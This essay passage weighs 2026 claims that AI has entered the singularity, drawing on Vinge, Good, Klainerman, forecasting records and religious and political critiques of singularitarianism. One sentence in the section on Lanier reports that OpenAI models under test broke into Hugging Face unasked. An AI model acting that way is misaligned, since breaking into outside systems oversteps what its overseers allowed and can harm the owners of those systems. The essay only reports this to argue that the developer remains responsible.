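In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) applied a two-part test drawn from Vinge: the improvement has to be recursive, and it has to carry AI beyond human intelligence. They found that AI met neither condition. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) gives their reason as AI's inability to learn while in use or make itself smarter. An ordinary model doesn't keep learning from its users once it is trained, but Good's argument needs only machines that help design their successors. Machines already do this, although people still direct the work. That autumn's mathematical proofs have made the second condition harder to judge than it was in July.

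Two South African experts interviewed in van Rooyen (2026), *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, accepted the same such test but reached different verdicts. Looser definitions make it easier to agree with Altman. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* treats the singularity as the moment AI becomes better than humans at generating results, and cites an expert who thinks Altman may be right.

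The most detailed reply came in October from Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who has spent much of his career on the stability of black holes. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) interprets "event horizon" as the point of no return at which a system can improve itself without human help, and asks whether AI has reached it. He lists the nearest candidates. AlphaZero became better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a framework that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, some of which make it better at rewriting. AlphaEvolve proposes improvements to algorithms, including ones used to train the model it runs on. Klainerman accepts that such systems improve parts of their own learning machinery, but denies that they come close to a general intelligence whose improvement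 sustains itself and keeps accelerating.

He compares the problem to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Chemists can produce many of the components, but reactions that work separately may fail together. In one experiment on making lipids, adding one more compound sharply reduced the yield. After seventy years, nobody has assembled a cell that keeps itself alive. The comparison fairly illustrates that working parts may not make a working whole. But a cell dies if it lacks one essential process, while people can keep the loop of AI research running by doing the steps that AI cannot. Companies can therefore automate the steps one at a time, and OpenAI's figures for its own agents show that they have been doing so.

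Klainerman also asks what a machine would have to optimize in order to discover calculus or general relativity. He thinks that training a system towards a goal people have set may produce unexpected abilities but gives no reason to expect new concepts. This is a serious question about science in general, but it matters less for AI research, where most of the progress since 2012 has come from larger and better-trained neural networks rather than from a new theory of intelligence. Klainerman is right, though, that AI has not yet crossed the threshold of autonomous self-improvement, because people still choose the goals, judge the results and decide what to train next. Altman's essay did not quite claim that it had, but readers could reasonably wonder whether his image of a horizon meant that.

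### Salesmen with a good record

All three speakers run companies that gain from excitement about AI. Musk announced his intelligence explosion while launching a product. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman spoke on the podcast, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家 (ITHome, 2026). Ars Technica's column *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) argues that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought about the future. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft accuses Musk and the big AI companies of "talking nonsense". Hassabis suggested at Stanford that some of the industry's messages might have ulterior motives, such as raising money. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he admitted choosing "a little bit provocative" terms himself to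 make governments and economists prepare. He also described what AI companies had so far as "soft self-improvement", meaning that AI makes engineers more productive, which is much less than his closing line on stage suggested.

People with a commercial interest in AI do not all take the same view of the singularity. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, dismissed talk of a singularity as speculation about an invented concept, IT之家 reports. A motive for making a claim is also not evidence that the claim is false, and these people's track record is a better guide to whether they are right.

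Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted well. Todd, whom critics had accused of believing the companies' hype, had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

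One group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI looked at a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median was almost exact for FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%), but too low for a test of simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%) and a test of hacking (by 20 percentage points). People who answer such a survey follow AI more closely than typical outsiders do, and 2025 was easier to foresee than 2026.

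The leaders' record is a reason to take their predictions seriously when they give a date and a result that others can check. Altman, for example, predicted in his 2025 essay that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out novel insights, and that year's mathematical results proved him right. Hassabis told Axios that artificial general intelligence could arrive in four years. By Todd's rule of thumb, that would mean some time between 2030 and 2038, though nobody has tested whether the rule holds over so much longer a period. The record doesn't support the claim that "we are in the singularity", because that claim gives neither a date nor a result to check.

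Company leaders have forecast AI's progress to within about a year. This counts against the claim that AI has already taken the world past Vinge's limit on prediction, since such accurate forecasts should not have been possible beyond it. Outsiders were less accurate, but they mostly foresaw the right developments and expected them too late.

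## The singularity as faith and as ideology

In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". The Rapture is the belief, popular among American evangelicals, that God will carry the faithful up to heaven before catastrophe strikes the earth. In *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an excerpt from a 2010 book, the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer remembers seeing paintings of the Rapture in gas stations in rural New Mexico. They showed cars crashing because their virtuous drivers had vanished. Lanier thought books on the singularity were as common in computer science departments as Rapture pictures were in evangelical bookstores.

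The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* calls MacLeod's phrase "clearly dismissive and ironic". Yet in the novel the nerds are right, because people do move their minds into machines and are conscious there. A forecast can resemble a religious hope and still come true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun in a single dense state. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis, but the evidence supported it.

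Critics have developed the joke into serious arguments about religion, politics and history. Most of these arguments, if true, would be better evidence about the people who believe in the singularity than about what machines will do.

### An apocalypse without God

The religion scholar Robert Geraci worked out the religious comparison in detail. In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008), he identified three elements that popular books on robotics share with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly one, and purified bodies to live there. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010), he drew mainly on books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The table sets out his comparison, with a last column that applies the same features to Good's 1965 argument.

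| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corrupt present | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, quick to forget and certain to die | Not part of the argument |
| A coming break | God will soon defeat evil, as he has planned | Evolution will soon and inevitably produce machines that surpass people | Yes, if someone builds an ultraintelligent machine |
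| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Robot bodies, then virtual ones | None |
| A new world | An eternal kingdom without evil | Cyberspace, then a universe that thinks | None, only machines far ahead of people |
| The dead | God raises them | Computers recreate their personalities | Not mentioned |

Kurzweil does little to hide the resemblance to religion. He has called his work a "spiritual quest", and Fisher and Severini report that he answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists. Good's argument shares little with religious apocalypses beyond the idea of a break in history. Refuting digital resurrection therefore does not refute Good's claim that machines could design better machines.

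The likeness is also incomplete in Kurzweil's case. Geraci and Robinson note that the theologian Noreen Herzfeld found advocates of a posthuman future at odds with most of Christianity's promises, even where the technology seems to offer similar benefits.

Geraci argues that the books matter whether or not their forecasts are plausible, because they shape public discussion and give particular reasons for funding robotics. He does not use the comparison with religion to refute the forecasts. He also thinks the religious background helped produce the beliefs, and he supports this by comparison with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when early industrial robots arrived in factories and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood. This is decent evidence that religion influences how a culture receives robots, but weaker evidence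 about where the idea of the singularity came from, because Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion.

The religious account would be a stronger criticism if it showed that wishes were distorting the forecasts. In a 2010 newspaper article excerpted in The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* (2010), Lanier wrote that the technical elite wants "some way of thinking that gives us an answer to death". If that wish shaped the forecasts, forecasters should tend to place the singularity just within their own lifetimes. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and did not find it. They did find that many predictors, expert or not, put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, which is a different reason to doubt the forecasts.

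The wish for eternal life also cannot explain why so many people who expect superhuman machines expect disaster. Good came to suspect that the machines would cause human extinction, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Disaster is a religious theme too. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, which calls the singularity a matter of faith, introduces Vinge's 1993 essay as "a paper about the end of the world". But the righteous are saved in the ancient apocalypses, while Yudkowsky and Soares fear a disaster that nobody survives, which offers little comfort.

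### The debt to Teilhard

Meghan O'Gieblyn, an essayist who had lost her evangelical faith, recognized its promises in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. In WNYC Studios' *Salvation Through Technology?*, she says transhumanism offered "basically everything that a religious worldview had once offered me", but through science. The Kurzweil Library's *God in the Machine* lists her 2017 essay about this.

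In a passage carried by the Oxford Martin School, O'Gieblyn traces the promises back through Christian thinkers. One of them, the Russian Nikolai Fedorov, expected people to raise the dead by "knowledge and common labour" instead of a miracle. In 1949 Teilhard proposed that a worldwide network of machines would let human minds merge, leading to the Omega Point and union with the divine. O'Gieblyn calls this an obvious precursor to Kurzweil's singularity. A 2017 article in Cabinet magazine likewise describes an "almost exact overlap" between Teilhard's and Kurzweil's visions, since both describe an unstoppable progression that ends in a cosmic mind.

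The resemblance is too close to dismiss, and Teilhard's influence could plausibly have passed through the biologist Julian Huxley. Huxley, a friend of Teilhard, wrote the introduction to the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man* and popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957. If Kurzweil's cosmic story descends from Teilhard's, that is a reason to ask what supports the ideas they share, above all the idea that history has a destination. The fitted curves don't support that idea, and neither Good's six steps nor the economists' equations depend on it.

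### Whether belief in it is blind

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) argued that belief in the singularity lacks evidence, whether or not it resembles a religion. They distinguished three views of what beliefs about momentous, unseen things require. Rationalists demand a proof or argument, empiricists demand direct perception, and fideists hold that one should believe without evidence, or even against it. The Bringsjords thought the arguments for a singularity within about a century failed, and that observation counted against it, because a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to converse. They concluded that belief in the singularity is fideism, which they would tolerate in religion, at best, but not in engineering.

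If the Bringsjords were right, the singularity could still happen, but nobody would have good grounds to expect it. As a commenter in the forum discussion *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* pointed out, someone who offers arguments for a belief is not a fideist, even if the arguments are bad, and a critic who thinks they are bad should say why. The three categories also fit forecasting poorly. A geologist who expects a large earthquake in California this century has no proof and cannot perceive the event, but has a record of past earthquakes and measurements of the strain in the rock. Vinge made a similar point in his reply to the Bringsjords, saying that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics and that planners should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

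The physicist Michael Nielsen took a better approach in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011). He split Vinge's argument into steps and asked how probable each one was, given those before it. Suppose someone gives human-level AI an 80% chance, rapid self-improvement after that a 50% chance, and a transformed world after that another 50%. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance of all three. This estimate neither accepts the singularity on faith nor dismisses it, and new evidence can change any of the three probabilities.

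The Bringsjords argued against the singularity by pointing out that AI systems could not converse as well as a toddler. AI systems now converse far better than any toddler, which is evidence for the singularity, at least for the prediction of human-level AI. A belief that evidence can support or undermine in this way is not blind faith.

How people treat failed dates is a better test of whether they hold a belief as a faith. The theologian Cole-Turner (2012) discussed Kurzweil alongside the Christian author Hal Lindsey, whose 1970 bestseller suggested that the end might come within about 40 years of Israel's founding in 1948. Lindsey kept writing books about a nearby end after that period ran out. Vinge did better, because he described in advance what a failed singularity would look like. Kurzweil has made dated forecasts and bet on one of them, but he judges his own predictions generously.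 In 2010 he rated 86% of his earlier ones correct or essentially correct.

*About the "Singularity"* (2013), published in the Kenyon Review, argues that asking whether the singularity is "true" misunderstands prophecy, which expresses what prophets think about human beings. That approach suits novels, but Kurzweil wants investors and governments to plan around his dates, so they need to know whether the dates are right.

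### Engineers and responsibility

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked six beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". The first is that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, and the last is that computers will control matter and life after a "criticality", perhaps in about 2020. Lanier himself expected huge and sudden changes from technology, but he insisted that particular people would be responsible for them. His main complaint was that people treated technology as autonomous, which he called "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy".

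Lanier's everyday example was the credit score. People borrow money they don't need because a simple program raises their score for it, then trust that score as a measure of their finances. "We make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem smart," he wrote. He feared that engineers who expected machines to take over soon would stop designing them to serve people, much as someone who expects the Rapture next year may not bother with this world's problems.

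All of this is relevant to how people talk and act in the meantime, but not to whether machines can improve themselves. Lanier had a point about how people talk. Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" without saying who started it, although his own company was one of those doing so. But Lanier went too far in writing that there is "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility". The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did something nobody had asked them to do, yet OpenAI was still responsible for the test, just as a dog's owner is responsible when the dog bites a visitor. Expecting a singularity also need not make people neglect the present, as some fear, since it has led others to spend their careers trying to make AI safe.

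### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader political case. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they combined the writings of leading figures with reporting on who funds whom and histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. *The TESCREAL Bundle* from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, states their conclusion that the values behind much of the drive for artificial general intelligence (AGI) have their roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

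Part of Gebru and Torres's argument is that transhumanism grew out of eugenics. The first eugenicists, following Francis Galton, tried to change which people had children. From the 1990s, genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within one generation, and Gebru and Torres regard transhumanism as this second wave of eugenics. Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was indeed a leading eugenicist. But these origins alone are weak evidence about what transhumanists believe now. Galton also invented the statistical method of correlation, which medical researchers use every day without sharing his views on breeding.

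Gebru and Torres argue that the attitudes survived as well, citing prejudiced statements by prominent members and an obsession with IQ. Such attitudes would be a serious fault in those people and could affect what they build. The criticism also applies to a weak point in the singularity arguments, since someone used to ranking people by IQ might too easily assume that intelligence has a natural scale. Even so, most of the 2026 evidence about self-improving AI concerns completed research tasks and benchmark scores.

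Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. An engineer can test a bridge because it has a stated purpose and load. If a company wants a system that can do anything, they argue, nobody can design tests to establish what it should and should not do, so the system is unsafe from the start. They recommend building systems with a defined scope. This is a reasonable objection to pursuing AGI, but it is too absolute, since testers can still look for particular dangers, such as skill at hacking. The people they criticize also doubt that anyone can test a superhuman machine well enough to trust it.

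Some of the seven movements bitterly oppose each other, which makes it harder to treat them as one ideology. Torres answers in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that AI's boosters and doomers have common origins. Gebru and Torres add that companies use talk of existential risk to present themselves as guardians of humanity while escaping blame for present harms, such as environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. The accusation is plausible for a company that warns of extinction and builds the technology anyway, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares well, because they want governments to stop the companies.

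If Gebru and Torres are right about everything, a singularity could still happen. It might even be more likely, since by their account wealthy believers have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements. Their critique would, however, be a reason to oppose the project.

### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini are more sympathetic to the believers. Their 2025 study argues that the two sides disagree less about the technology than about how history works. "Transformationalists" expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics" doubt it. Each side has strong and weak members:

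| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The change is likely, if trends continue and superintelligence is feasible (Bostrom) | The change is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman) |
| Skeptics | Long-run forecasting is worthwhile, but the curves will level off (Modis) | Such forecasts mean little, or deserve less attention than near-term ones (the philosopher Margaret Boden) |

The weak skeptics are closer to Kurzweil than they seem. Modis replaced the exponential with an S-curve but shared the faith that some curve fits. In 2005 he fitted one that predicted internet use would level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at 92% and rising. The weak transformationalists have a similar problem. Bostrom avoided Kurzweil's extrapolations by relying on surveys of experts, but about 68% of the people surveyed came from conferences run by the survey's organizers.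 If many of them already believed in the singularity, his data reflected its assumptions.

Fisher and Severini write that three questions divide the camps: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks to further progress. They say the answers "are not liable to scientific proof". That is probably right for the third question over centuries, but it was too pessimistic about the near term. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that learning from humans will not lead to better than human performance, and AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are strong evidence against it. METR has since measured the speed of research inside a company. Technical facts can therefore change a reasonable person's mind about the next few years, though forecasts for 2100 still depend mostly on ideas about history.

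Vinge thought competition would make the singularity unavoidable if it was possible. Fisher and Severini's most useful argument is that belief in this inevitability creates the competition, because a company or state that thinks someone will build AGI anyway has a strong reason to try to be first. They propose adding a "competition explosion" to Chalmers's explosions of intelligence and speed.

OpenAI's origins show how believing that AI is inevitable can contribute to the race to build it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible and that, since it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. That December they helped found OpenAI, which became a rival to Google. Bank runs work in a similar way. Depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Their forecast is correct,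 but the failure was not inevitable, because a guarantee for their deposits could have prevented it. Belief in inevitability is only part of the cause of the AI race, since profit and national rivalry would drive some of it anyway.

### What the word suggests

Fisher and Severini accuse some technologists of relying on a "reified metaphor", a figure of speech that people treat as a real thing with powers of its own. Their example is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, whose 2023 book presents AI as a "coming wave". The metaphor implies that no one is creating AI and that people can at most prepare for it.

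"Singularity" has a similar effect. It suggests a single point in time, although Good gave no timetable and Ord doubted that rounds of improvement could become arbitrarily short. It also suggests a single direction, because a curve near its asymptote only rises, whereas real growth can level off or collapse. And it suggests that nobody decides anything, because an equation for growth has no term for people changing their minds.

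Even Vinge's argument from competition is about people's decisions. Yudkowsky once shared Vinge's doubt that anyone could stop the process, telling Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he did not see how any law could delay AI for very long when computers were everywhere. He now campaigns for an international halt, which may fail but is based on the premise that governments can still choose what happens.

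"Explosion" fits Good's argument better. In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits can cause others to split. If each causes 1.01 more on average, the rate of splitting rises about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations, but if each causes 0.99, the reaction dies out. The dispute over Good's argument is similarly about whether each improvement leads to enough further improvement. A chain reaction also stays finite and ends when the fuel runs out, and operators of nuclear power stations keep it steady by holding the number at 1. However, "explosion" suggests violence and great speed, neither of which follows from Good's six steps.

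The "takeoff" metaphor allows for a slow or fast ascent and an eventual leveling off. It also illustrates a point of no return more clearly than a black hole does, because a crew can abandon a takeoff until the aircraft is moving too fast to stop on the remaining runway. But the metaphor implies a pilot and a destination, and the arguments don't guarantee either.

"Transition" suggests a passage, possibly a long one, between two lasting conditions. The demographic transition fits this well because it had no single date and resulted from the choices of billions of people. The word also suits slow enhancement or the gradual spread of AI through an economy. It is too mild for a runaway, and it implies that things will settle down afterward, which none of the arguments establishes.
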